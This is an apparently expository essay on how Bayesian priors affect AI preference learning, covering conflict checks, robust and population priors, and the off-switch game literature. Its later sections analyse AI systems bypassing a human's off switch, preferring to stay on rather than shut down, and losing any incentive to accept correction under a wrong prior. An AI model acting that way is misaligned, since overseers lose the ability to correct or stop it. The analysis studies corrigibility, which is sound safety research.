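Repairing a wrong prior is harder than detecting one, partly because a developer can't tell what caused a conflict between the prior and the data from the conflict alone. The developer can choose a prior that strong evidence can override, or estimate a new one from other people's data. The second approach works well on average but badly for people whose values are rare.

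### How surprising the ratings are

The prior and the human model together predict what the average rating will be. In the privacy example, the prediction is a normal distribution centred on the prior mean m, with variance

τ² + σ²/n

Here τ² accounts for the person's value differing from m, and σ²/n accounts for noise in the average. The check computes the probability, under this prediction, of an average at least as far from m as the observed one. Suppose ten ratings average 2. Under the narrow prior, the predicted average has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.81, so 2 is 2.5 standard deviations away and the tail probability is about 0.013. Under the wide prior, the standard deviation is 3.07 and the tail probability is about 0.5.

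*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) traces the method to a general model check that Box proposed in 1980, which Evans and Moshonov adapted to priors in 2006. In *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) give an example with a prior centred on 0.5 and a width of 1. They drew 20 observations from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The observations averaged 4.09, and the tail probability was 0.0005. With the distribution centred on 0 instead, the average was 0.26 and the tail probability was 0.81.

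They also found that conclusions become fragile when prior and data conflict. If a small share of another prior is mixed into the original, the data could favour the other prior over the original by a factor of at most 4.7 without the conflict, but up to 2,097 with it. An alternative prior with an initial share of one in a thousand could therefore end up with 68% of the posterior when there is a conflict, compared with at most 0.5% when there is none. For ten ratings averaging 2, the same worst-case factor is about 28 for the narrow prior and 6 for the wide one.

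The check needs a fair amount of data. A single rating of 2 has a tail probability of 0.33 under the narrow prior, well above the customary threshold of 0.05. If the true value is 2, the tail probability falls below that threshold about 75% of the time after ten ratings and 94% of the time after twenty. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for clinical trials, uses the same threshold by default. In a service with many users, this threshold produces many false alarms, because it flags one user in twenty even when the prior describes the population perfectly.

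A wrong prior is even harder to detect from choices. With ten choices, the tail probability under the narrow prior falls below 0.05 only when the choices are unanimous, and a person whose true value is 2 chooses privacy all ten times in only 28% of cases.

The check also misses priors that are too wide. If the true value is 0.1, the average rating will usually be close to 0, where the wide prior is centred, so the tail probability is high.

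### A wrong prior or a wrong rating

The tail probability depends on the average rating, regardless of why that average is high. If a person is indifferent to privacy but rates everything two points too high, the prior is exactly right, yet the average of 2 still gives the narrow learner a tail probability of 0.013.

Al-Labadi and Evans recommend testing the model of the data before the prior, because checking a prior is pointless if the model has failed. For ratings, that test uses their scatter around the average, and it catches some errors. Suppose the learner assumes a noise level of 6 when the true level is 2. Ten ratings averaging 2 then have a tail probability of 0.31 under the narrow prior, so their average no longer shows a conflict with the prior. But the ratings vary far less than the learner expects, so the test of the model reveals the mistake.

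This test can't detect systematic error, which leaves the scatter unchanged, so the human model passes and the learner attributes the conflict to the prior. The learner can allow for systematic error in advance, but that doesn't show whether the prior or the human model is wrong. With an allowance of width 1, the tail probability under the narrow prior rises from 0.013 to 0.12, which hides the conflict.

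Statisticians have the same difficulty when they combine data from several sources. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025), which applies conflict measures to influenza data, notes that finding the source responsible for a conflict often takes further investigation. For a person's values, that could mean asking about privacy in a different format or finding out how the person understood the rating scale.

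If the prior is at fault, the simplest repair is to make it less informative, as *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes a more disciplined version, in which the analyst prepares a series of priors before seeing the data and moves along it until the conflict disappears. This avoids inventing a prior to suit the results. The paper adds that sometimes no repair is needed because there are enough data to outweigh the prior.

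Removing the conflict doesn't remove the prior's influence. Widening the narrow prior from 0.5 to 0.8 is enough to raise the tail probability to 0.05, but the estimate after ten ratings averaging 2 rises only from 0.77 to 1.23, still well below 2. A developer who stops widening the prior as soon as the check passes will often stop too early.

### Priors that give way to strong evidence

Some priors need no repair after a conflict because their influence fades when the evidence is far from their centre. The difference lies in the tails. The estimate settles where the prior's pull towards m balances the ratings' pull towards their average, and a prior's pull is the rate at which the logarithm of its density falls:

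Gaussian pull = (θ − m)/τ²

Student-t pull = (ν + 1)(θ − m) / (νs² + (θ − m)²)

The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like the Gaussian but has heavier tails. Its scale s plays roughly the role of the width, and lowering its degrees of freedom ν makes the tails heavier. The Gaussian's pull keeps growing with distance, but the Student-t's grows at first and then fades, because the squared distance in the pull's denominator eventually outgrows the distance in its numerator.

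A Student-t prior centred on 0 with a scale of 0.5 and three degrees of freedom pulls most strongly at 0.87. Its pull is 1.7 at 2, compared with 8 for the narrow Gaussian prior, and 0.2 at 20, compared with 80 for the Gaussian. The table shows where the posterior peaks after ten ratings.

| Average of ten ratings | Gaussian prior, width 0.5 | Student-t prior, scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
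| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 3.58 |
| 20 | 7.69 | 19.92 |

After ten ratings, the Gaussian estimate is 38% of their average, whatever that average is. The Student-t estimate is a smaller share of the average when the ratings are close to the prior mean and nearly all of it when they are far away. If the ten ratings average 2, the Student-t estimate is still much too low, because the evidence weakens the prior's influence without removing it. After a hundred ratings averaging 2, the Student-t estimate is 1.93 and the Gaussian estimate is 1.72.

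Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, compared heavy-tailed priors for regression coefficients and distinguished two ways a prior can conflict with the data. Its centre can be very far from the truth, or its scale can be much too small.

A Student-t prior only partly solves the problem of a distant centre. As the centre moves further away, its influence on the coefficient's estimate disappears, but it still affects the estimated noise and so the reported uncertainty. Gagnon found that this remaining effect also disappears with a log-Pareto-tailed normal prior, so in the limit the posterior is the same as it would be without the conflicting prior. This distribution matches the normal curve over a central region, typically holding 95% of the probability, and then falls even more slowly than a Student-t.

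Neither distribution works well when its scale is much too small. The whole Student-t, including its tails, shrinks to a spike at its centre. If its scale in the privacy example were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the posterior after ten ratings averaging 2 would peak at about 0.01. Gagnon proposes a density that follows the normal curve near the centre and is constant everywhere farther out. This resolves both kinds of conflict, but the area under the curve is infinite, so it isn't a true probability distribution. It therefore fails when there are more unknown coefficients than observations, as happens when a learner has many values to infer and few answers.

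Heavy-tailed priors have other drawbacks. Gagnon describes a grey area between no conflict and clear conflict, where the log-Pareto-tailed prior, the most similar to the normal, distorts the estimate most. In the table, the Student-t does no better than the Gaussian when the ratings average 1. A heavy-tailed prior can also leave two very different answers plausible. After a single rating of 8, the posterior under the Student-t prior has one peak at 0.45, which corresponds to the rating being a fluke, and another at 4.7, which corresponds to the person caring a great deal about privacy. A system that acts on the higher peak may change its behaviour abruptly after one more answer.

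The largest drawback of a heavy-tailed prior comes from Gagnon's explicit assumption that the data are trustworthy and should therefore override the prior in any serious conflict. Human feedback isn't always trustworthy. Heavy tails help a learner recover from a bad first guess, but they also make it easier for bad feedback to mislead the learner. Suppose the person is indifferent to privacy, but a badly worded question makes ten ratings average 4. The Student-t learner estimates 3.58 and the Gaussian learner 1.54.

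Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that normal priors are often a poor default. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied programs that learn by trial and error how much reward each action will bring. They pooled the weights of trained networks from 18 environments and found heavier tails than a normal distribution allows. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior, which pulls weights toward its centre with the same strength at every distance, improved performance, and a prior learned from other tasks improved it further. These are priors over network weights, so the results are only weak evidence about the shape of human values.

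### Mixing a narrow prior with a wide one

A mixture prior gives similar protection in a form that is easier to interpret. It combines a narrow prior with a wide one:

p(θ) = (1 − w) × narrow + w × wide

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes how clinical statisticians use such mixtures to borrow information from earlier trials. The weight w is the prior probability that this information is irrelevant to the present case. For the assistant, w would be the prior probability that this user is unlike the people the narrow prior describes.

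Bayes' rule also updates w, the weight on the wide prior. If w starts at 10%, ten ratings averaging 0 reduce it to 3%. If they average 2, w rises to 34% and the posterior mean is 1.16. If they average 4, w rises above 99.9% and the learner behaves almost as if it had only the wide prior.

Making the wide component extremely wide can make the learner keep a wrong narrow prior, because a distribution spread over a huge range gives little probability to any particular average, including the observed one. If the wide component had a width of 100 instead of 3, ten ratings averaging 2 would reduce its weight from 10% to 2%, despite their conflict with the narrow prior. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that the paradox arises because analysts hold w fixed while they widen the component, and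 that choosing w and the width together avoids it. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) finds that a wide component that carries as much information as one observation adapts faster to a conflict than a much wider one. In the privacy example, that component would have a width of 2.

The conflict check can also set the weight of the wide prior. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a method that adds the smallest share of the wide prior that removes the conflict. With a threshold of 0.05 and ten ratings averaging 2, the share is 7% and the estimate is 1.08. The method leaves the narrow prior unchanged when there is no conflict. But it uses the same ratings both to choose the prior and to update it, so the learner's stated uncertainty will tend to be too small.

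### Learning the prior from other people

A developer can estimate the prior from people the system has already served, rather than guess it and repair it later. This matters most for new users because, as Arcanjo and colleagues point out, everything specific to a user comes from the prior until that user makes a first choice.

Suppose the assistant has ten ratings from each of 100 users. The users' averages differ partly because their values differ and partly because the ratings are noisy, so the variance of the averages estimates τ² + σ²/n. If that variance is 0.65, subtracting the 0.4 due to noise leaves 0.25, which implies a prior width of 0.5. The mean of the averages supplies the prior mean. This method is called empirical Bayes. A hierarchical model also puts a prior on the population's mean and width, so uncertainty about the population carries over into each user's estimate.

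The prior's width is harder to learn than its mean. Data from 100 users determine the population mean to within about 0.16, but a rough 95% interval for the width runs from 0.26 to 0.66. That range matters for a narrow prior, because a prior with a width of 0.26 carries the same weight as 59 ratings, while one with a width of 0.66 carries the same weight as 9.

A worse mistake is to confuse uncertainty about the population mean with how much people differ. The 1,000 ratings give the mean a standard error of 0.08. A developer who used 0.08 as the prior width would give the prior as much weight as more than 600 ratings, and that weight would grow as more users joined. The recommendation method in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) prevents this by fixing the prior's strength at a chosen value, however many observations exist for a group of past users.

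Sharing information in this way has a famous justification that doesn't depend on the users resembling one another. James and Stein proved in 1961 that, when estimating several unrelated quantities at once, pulling all the estimates towards a common point gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving them alone. A later version pulls towards the overall mean. For J users, it puts the following weight on each user's own average:

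1 − (J − 3)(σ²/n) / Σ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ȳᵢ is one user's average and ȳ is the mean of all users' averages. With the 100 users above, the weight is 40%, close to the narrow learner's 38%. The improvement holds for any true values if there are at least four users and the noise is normal and of known size.

Other people's data can also show which preferences go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) presents a method that learns these patterns from past users' complete profiles, then infers a new user's remaining preferences from a few answers. The correlations between values are then measured rather than assumed, at least for values that past users revealed.

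### The cost to people with unusual values

James and Stein's result concerns the total error across users, which can fall even when some users' errors rise. When users' values match the narrow prior, its average squared error after ten ratings is 0.15, compared with 0.37 for the wide prior, but its expected squared error for a user whose true value is 2 is 1.57. About 7% of users would have a smaller expected error with the wide prior.

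A person at 2 must give the narrow learner almost 80 ratings to get the accuracy that the average user gets from ten. A learner with no prior would need 26 ratings from the same person.

The problem is more serious when unusual users form a group. Suppose 90% of users have values centred on 0 and 10% have values centred on 2, with a spread of 0.5 within each group. A developer who fits a single normal prior to everyone gets a mean of 0.2 and a width of 0.78. After ten ratings, the average squared error is 0.19 for the majority and 0.69 for the minority. The overall average is only 0.24, which can hide the minority's larger error. A mixture prior with one component for each group would help, since ten ratings averaging 2 would give an estimate of 1.64 instead of 1.29. But the developer has to discover that the second group exists before building one.

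Recent experiments with language models have found this pattern in reward models designed to adapt to individuals. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on two benchmarks where some preferences were more common among users than others. One method, which infers a hidden description of each user, correctly predicted 87% of the majority's choices on the first benchmark but only 50% of the choices of the 15% of users with the least common preferences. On the second benchmark, the figures were 77% and 31%. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 31% suggests that the model was applying the majority's preferences to people who wanted the opposite.

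Further training on users with rare preferences, the obvious repair, raised accuracy for the minority from 70% to 87% on the first benchmark but lowered it for the majority from 89% to 74%. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a specialist model for each group, then trained a single model to reproduce the judgements of the specialist for each user's group. The single model reached 75% for the minority and 91% for the majority, both higher than the starting model's figures, though a gap of 16 percentage points remained. Their method requires each user's group to be known during training, but not afterwards.

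An imbalanced starting point can also be slow to correct. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a shared reward model on data from 40 simulated users, then adapted it to each user with a few steps of training on that user's data. The users disagreed about whether answers should be elementary or advanced and whether they should be humorous. The shared model's initial weights play a similar role to a Bayesian prior, though they are not one, because they determine the predictions before the model adapts to a particular user.

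With ten users in each of the four groups, the opposing preferences cancelled out, so the shared model at first did no better than chance. Ten steps of adaptation raised its accuracy to 93% and corrected 92% of its wrong predictions. When 30 of the 40 users preferred elementary answers, ten steps corrected only 2% of the wrong predictions, and accuracy stayed at 62%.

The imbalanced model was much more confident in its errors than the balanced model. Where it initially preferred the wrong answer, it gave that answer a reward 27 higher on average than the right one, compared with 2.3 for the balanced model. Under the usual choice model, a difference of 2.3 gives the user's actual choice a probability of about 1 in 11, and a difference of 27 gives it about 1 in 500 billion. The ten steps mostly moved the imbalanced model in the right direction, but the initial difference was too large for them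 to overcome.

Drawing users equally from each group during the shared training raised accuracy after ten steps to 92%. Doubling the length of the shared training without rebalancing raised it to 91%, so the imbalance mostly slowed the learning rather than preventing it. Rebalancing helped much less with 34 real annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. In a single run, the rebalanced method reached 64% accuracy after 240 steps of adaptation, and the ordinary one reached 63%.

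*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests population priors more directly. Its system chooses among six teaching styles for a student who asks 24 questions, and learns from the student's choice between two answers to each question. Language models played the students. The score is the percentage of the avoidable loss from showing random styles that the system eliminates, so random choice scores 0 and a perfect system would score 100.

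| Method | Eight new written profiles | Students built from shared traits |
|---|---|---|
| Learns each student alone | 30 | 27 |
| Learns the population mean, with a preset spread | 23 | 37 |
| Learns the population's mean and spread | 48 | 44 |

Learning only the population mean helped with students built from a common list of traits but made results worse with the eight written profiles. The profiles had less in common, with shared preferences accounting for 7% of the variation in how well the styles suited students, compared with 13% for the students built from traits. Puech and colleagues suggest that the mean pulled estimates of students' preferences towards values that fitted them poorly. Their method also learns how students are spread around the mean, and replacing that learned spread with a single tight cluster increased the avoidable loss by 9% to 30%.

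The system also has two safeguards. One is that it uses the population prior only if that prior has predicted past students' choices better than learning about each student separately. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the system's loss with this safeguard was about equal to that of learning about each user separately. Without it, the loss was 13% higher than that of separate learning. But the safeguard depends on average performance across past students, so the system can keep using the prior for an unusual student whose choices it predicts badly.

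The other protection does apply to individuals. Part of the prior is always a broad component for students unlike any seen so far, with a weight of at least 20/(20 + n) after n students. This minimum is half the prior after 20 students and about 5% after 350. The decrease is reasonable if new kinds of student become rarer, but it also means that the prior allows less for an unusual student who arrives late than for one who arrives early.

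It is less certain how much individual data can achieve with real people than with simulated students, whose preferences are clear by design. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separated shared from individual preferences in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Adapting to a new user from a few examples never did better than using the shared preferences alone. This is weak evidence for a narrow population prior, because the method matched only about half of users to their own preferences even in a favourable artificial test. The paper attributes the null result to what its method could recover from the available data, and does not conclude that people's preferences are all alike.

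## How the prior affects asking, acting and accepting correction

In the examples so far, the learner received ratings and choices regardless of its beliefs. A working system usually has to ask for them, which takes people's time and patience. Whether it asks depends on the probability it assigns to an answer changing its plans, and that probability depends on the prior width. A learner that has a narrow prior with the wrong mean may never collect the evidence that would correct it.

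### What an answer is worth

Suppose the privacy assistant can switch on location sharing, which gives this person convenience worth 1 but causes a loss of privacy worth θ to them. The action is then worth 1 − θ. Both learners start with an estimate of 0 for θ, so they estimate that the action is worth +1. The true value of θ is 2, which makes the action worth −1.

Let m now stand for the believed worth of the action and τ for the width of that belief. A learner that doesn't ask will act if m is positive and otherwise do nothing, so it expects to gain m or 0, whichever is larger. A learner that first gets a perfect answer will act only if the action's true worth U is positive. Before asking, it expects the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. For a normal belief that average is

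mΦ(m/τ) + τφ(m/τ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative probability. Subtracting what the learner expects without asking gives the same expression for positive and negative m:

value of asking = τφ(m/τ) − |m|Φ(−|m|/τ)

The table applies this to location sharing.

| Prior width | Believed chance that the action is harmful | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
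| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 43% | 1.93 |

The actual value of an answer would be 1, because it would prevent an action worth −1. If asking reduces value by between 0.004 and 0.76, the wide learner asks and the narrow learner acts without asking. If location sharing then produces no feedback, the narrow learner never discovers its error. A very wide prior makes the learner too willing to ask. With a width of 6, it would ask even if doing so lost almost twice the value of the answer, and if its first guess had been right, it would have gained nothing by asking.

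The formula assumes a perfect answer, but ratings are noisy. It gives the value of n ratings if τ is replaced by τ√(n/(k + n)), the standard deviation of the change the learner expects in its estimate. One rating is then worth 0.57 to the wide learner and about 10⁻¹⁸ to the narrow one. The wide learner would drop its plan after a single rating above 1.44, but the narrow learner would do so only after one above 17. When θ is 2, even ten ratings would change the narrow learner's decision only 17% of the time.

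Answers are worth more when the learner can reuse them. If a question carries a penalty of 0.1, the learner with the narrow prior will ask for a perfect answer once it expects the answer to settle at least 24 decisions of this kind. A narrow prior is therefore most dangerous in one-off decisions, and in systems that calculate each question's value only from its effect on the next decision.

### Learning from its own actions

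In Thompson sampling, a common method of learning by trial and error, the learner draws one value at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that value were true. The more uncertain the learner is, the more often it tries actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best.

Ratings correct some errors more easily than others. If the person rates location sharing each time it is on, both learners will try it, get bad ratings and learn from them. But suppose the assistant also underrates a tracker blocker, which adds privacy worth θ and reduces convenience by 1. Both learners believe the blocker's net value is −1 when it is really +1, and they get a rating only when they switch it on.

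The wide learner draws a positive value for the blocker 37% of the time, so it first tries the blocker after about three decisions on average. One average rating then makes it prefer the blocker. The narrow learner draws a positive value only 2.3% of the time, so it first tries the blocker after about 44 decisions on average. It needs 16 average ratings before it values the blocker as highly as doing nothing, and collecting them takes about 170 decisions. A learner that always took the action with the highest expected value would never try the blocker, even with the wide prior.

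Simchowitz and colleagues proved a general limit on the damage. They compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one, averaging over users drawn from the right prior. Over H decisions, the expected total rewards differ by at most

2 × H² × ε × B

Here B is the largest possible gap in average reward between two actions, and ε is the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The horizon H is squared because a wrong prior can change the choice at every step, and each changed choice can affect all later ones. The bound is tight in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

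No learner can lose more than H × B in total, so the bound is useful only for small errors, with ε below 1/(2H), or 0.05 for ten decisions. For two normal priors of equal width, the centres must then lie within about an eighth of a width of each other, though this is a rough guide because the simple form of the bound assumes rewards within a fixed range. The narrow learner's centre is four widths from the truth, which is too far for the bound to be useful.

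For any fixed problem, however, Thompson sampling's average loss per decision shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows, provided the prior gives every possibility some probability. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, explain why this doesn't conflict with the worst-case analysis, where the hardest problem can change with the number of decisions. A longer run may then come with a prior that gives the truth even less probability.

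They also point out that a strong prior saves effort by screening out options. An option with less than a 1 in T chance of being best gets fewer than one try on average in T decisions if the prior is right. But the same screening keeps a learner with a wrong prior from getting the data that would show its mistake.

With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues bound the extra loss per decision from a wrong prior by √(A/2 × D), where A is the number of options and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed prior from the true one for each option. The bound doesn't depend on the number of decisions, so it doesn't shrink with time. For normal priors of equal width τ whose means differ by b, it becomes (|b|/2τ) × √A. With two options and means that differ by a tenth of τ, it is about 0.07 per decision. Cai and colleagues also give an example in which the loss per decision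 does stay constant.

When an assistant's model of a person is wrong, the prior's influence can be permanent. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses Thompson sampling by a learner that considers two models, both of which may be wrong. Suppose the assistant thinks a person must be either a privacy lover or a convenience lover, and picks default settings to match. If the person gets used to whatever defaults they have and rates them well, acting on either theory produces evidence for it. The assistant then settles permanently on one theory, possibly the wrong one, and its prior affects which. If the person instead tires of whatever defaults they have, acting on either theory produces evidence against it, and the assistant switches between them forever. If one theory fits better under both sets of defaults, the assistant settles on that theory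 whatever its prior, as long as the prior doesn't rule that theory out.

### Choosing which questions to ask

In active preference learning, a learner that can ask only a few questions picks the comparison it expects to learn most from. The usual measure is information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's values. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but someone who knew the person's values could.

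An assistant that chooses questions by expected information gain favors topics where its prior is wide. A choice between two settings that differ by θ has an expected gain of 0.48 bits under the wide prior and 0.04 bits under the narrow one. Suppose the assistant has the wide prior on notifications and the narrow prior on privacy, and the person is indifferent to notifications. It will ask about notifications roughly 16 times before a question about privacy has the same expected gain. Until then, its estimate for privacy stays at 0, because it chooses questions based on its stated uncertainty, not its actual error.

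*Asking Smarter Questions* addresses this with a modified prior that is flat over the features the person's demonstrations taught badly and keeps what they implied about the features they taught well. The first questions are therefore about the badly taught features. Across 20 simulated set-ups, the resulting behaviour scored on average 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four comparisons in a kitchen task where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Aiming questions at the neglected features without changing the misleading prior worked less well.

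In *Asking Smarter Questions*, twelve people also taught a simulated robot to carry a mug by answering ten comparisons for each task. The modified prior significantly improved what the robot learned, as did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about, and the two worked better together. In this experiment the robot knew exactly which feature had been neglected, which it would normally have to infer. In the simulations, telling people about the uncertain feature had a drawback when only one feature needed attention. Performance peaked early and then declined, because people who concentrate on one feature reveal nothing about how to balance it against the rest.

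Most reward models are now neural networks, whose uncertainty is hard to compute. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a normal distribution over 200 combinations of a network's parameters instead of over every parameter. They tested this and four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons in each. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random questions for all five methods. It was less dependable to choose the questions on which sampled models disagreed most, or those with the least predictable answers. An answer can be unpredictable because the person is torn, in which case it reveals little.

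The main tests used simulated people with one consistent set of preferences. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between annotators, which a single bell-shaped belief can't represent.

### The off-switch game

Letting a person stop a system is also a way of asking them a question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human, who knows U, to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about U.

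The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative. If the human never makes a mistake, they allow the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting amounts to getting a perfect answer. If the robot's belief is also normal, Δ equals the value of asking calculated above. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

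This result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence. If it regarded being switched off as a random event, waiting could never be better than the best alternative. The result also does not show how large the incentive is. For location sharing, the incentive is 0.76 for the wide learner and 0.004 for the narrow one, so the narrow learner would bypass the person to avoid a delay with a penalty of 0.01.

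People do make mistakes. Under the logistic choice model, the human allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the reciprocal of this β, so a higher value of theirs means more mistakes. For any normally distributed U, the average of U × π(U) equals m times the average of π, plus τ² times the average slope of π. That slope is βπ(1 − π). Subtracting the value of the better alternative gives

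Δ = βτ² × E[π(1 − π)] − |m| × Pr(C)

Here E means the average over the robot's belief about U. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess, by stopping an action it favours or allowing one it would have rejected.

The second term is what the overrides would cost if they were unrelated to U. The first is the benefit of their being related to it, and it depends on three things:

- β, which measures how closely the human's decisions follow their interests
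- τ², the variance of the robot's belief, so doubling the width multiplies this factor by four
- E[π(1 − π)], which measures how unpredictable the human's decision is, since a decision the robot could have predicted gives it little information

As β approaches infinity, the formula reduces to the value of a perfect answer. The table applies the formula to location sharing with β = 1.

| | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
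|---|---|---|
| Benefit of informed overrides | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Cost if overrides were random | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Incentive to wait, Δ | −0.23 | 0.60 |
| Lowest β at which the learner waits | About 8 | About 0.2 |

The narrow learner waits for the person's decision only if β is at least 8, which means the person misjudges an action worth 1 or −1 only about once in 3,000 times. The wide learner waits even for someone who misjudges it 45% of the time. A person with β = 1 would actually stop location sharing 73% of the time, so waiting would reduce the average loss from 1 to 0.27.

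Confidence is sometimes justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

### How uncertain should the system be?

These formulas use the width of the learner's current belief, so the incentive to wait changes as evidence arrives. After ten ratings averaging 2, the narrow learner still favours location sharing, but now values it at only 0.23. Its incentive to consult a person who makes no mistakes has risen from 0.004 to 0.07. The wide learner's incentive has fallen from 0.76 to 0.02 because it has already decided against location sharing. A weak incentive to wait does little harm when the learner already plans to do the right thing.

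Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a system is safest when it is as uncertain as possible. In the simulation, a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer. Customers' values follow a normal distribution, and the robot receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The designer can make the robot less certain than it should be, for example by telling it that the signal is noisier than it really is.

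Greater assumed uncertainty kept increasing the robot's incentive to defer. But its average value to customers peaked when the assumed width equalled that of the true posterior, the belief a correctly informed Bayesian would hold. Beyond that width, the robot became less useful. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from, because a robot that discounts good evidence has trouble deciding which action to propose.

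The simulation's designer could identify the right prior width because they knew the true distribution of customers. As shown earlier, a developer who may have set the prior mean wrongly should use a wider prior.

### Other versions of the game

A normally distributed belief makes large surprises very improbable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to beliefs of any shape and any pattern of human error. Waiting is better than acting if the expected harm that the human would correctly prevent is greater than the expected benefit that they would mistakenly block.

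A small chance of disaster can justify waiting even when a system is nearly sure that an action is good. Suppose it gives the action a 99.9% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −500. If it couldn't ask, it would act, because the expected value is about 0.5. But consulting someone who always stops the disaster is better than acting, even if that person also blocks the harmless action almost half the time. A bell-shaped prior centered on 1 with a width of 0.5 gives almost no probability to such a disaster.

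The original game has one round, and waiting carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes both assumptions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a robot works out and pursues a human's goals. Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction or shutdown.) In a game of 100 rounds, if the human responds to the robot's first proposal by ordering a shutdown, the robot still has 99 rounds to find a better action, so it prefers to stay on and propose something else. Adding a "wait" reply fixes this example, because the human can then reject a proposal without ending the game, and an order to shut down means that no available action is worthwhile.

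When asking has a downside, the best policy is sometimes to act without asking. A household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be useless. According to the essay, most of the failures in its examples are mild, since the robots tend to pause or look for more information instead of doing what the human rejected. A commenter argued that a wrong human model or a wrong prior over values is the more serious danger. A robot that knows exactly how people make mistakes can allow for those mistakes.

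The human may also lack information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. The table shows the payoff from running the code.

| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
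|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. But the pair can average 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. The best policy sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the human is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. The extra information never lowers the payoff, so a system can become more useful while deferring less.

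### Errors that remove the incentive

The guarantees above assume that the robot draws the right conclusions from what the human does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in the robot's reward model can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. If a harmful action looks good under every set of values that the faulty model allows, the robot will still rate the action as good whatever the human tells it. Carey notes that an erroneous prior can cause the same problem, and that the paper's examples need only trivial changes to show this.

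The privacy assistant can fail in this way too. If its prior excludes values of θ above 1, as in the earlier example, the assistant is certain that location sharing is never worth less than 0. Asking about it then has exactly zero value, and waiting for a person who sometimes makes mistakes has negative value. When the person tries to stop location sharing, the assistant can only conclude that they have made a mistake. The wide prior gave a 37% chance that the action was harmful before it was cut off, so the failure comes from the values the prior excludes.

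Carey considers several repairs. Programming the robot to obey shutdown orders helps only if it can't avoid the situations in which people give them. A large reward for shutting down gives even a properly working robot a reason to switch itself off. If shutting down is exactly as attractive as continuing, small side benefits, such as reusing the off switch's parts, can determine what the robot does. Carey instead recommends adding a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and designing the rest of the system so that it has no incentive to disable the module even when its prior or reward model is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

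Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left model errors for later work. They also acknowledged that their game makes the off switch the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

### Fully updated deference

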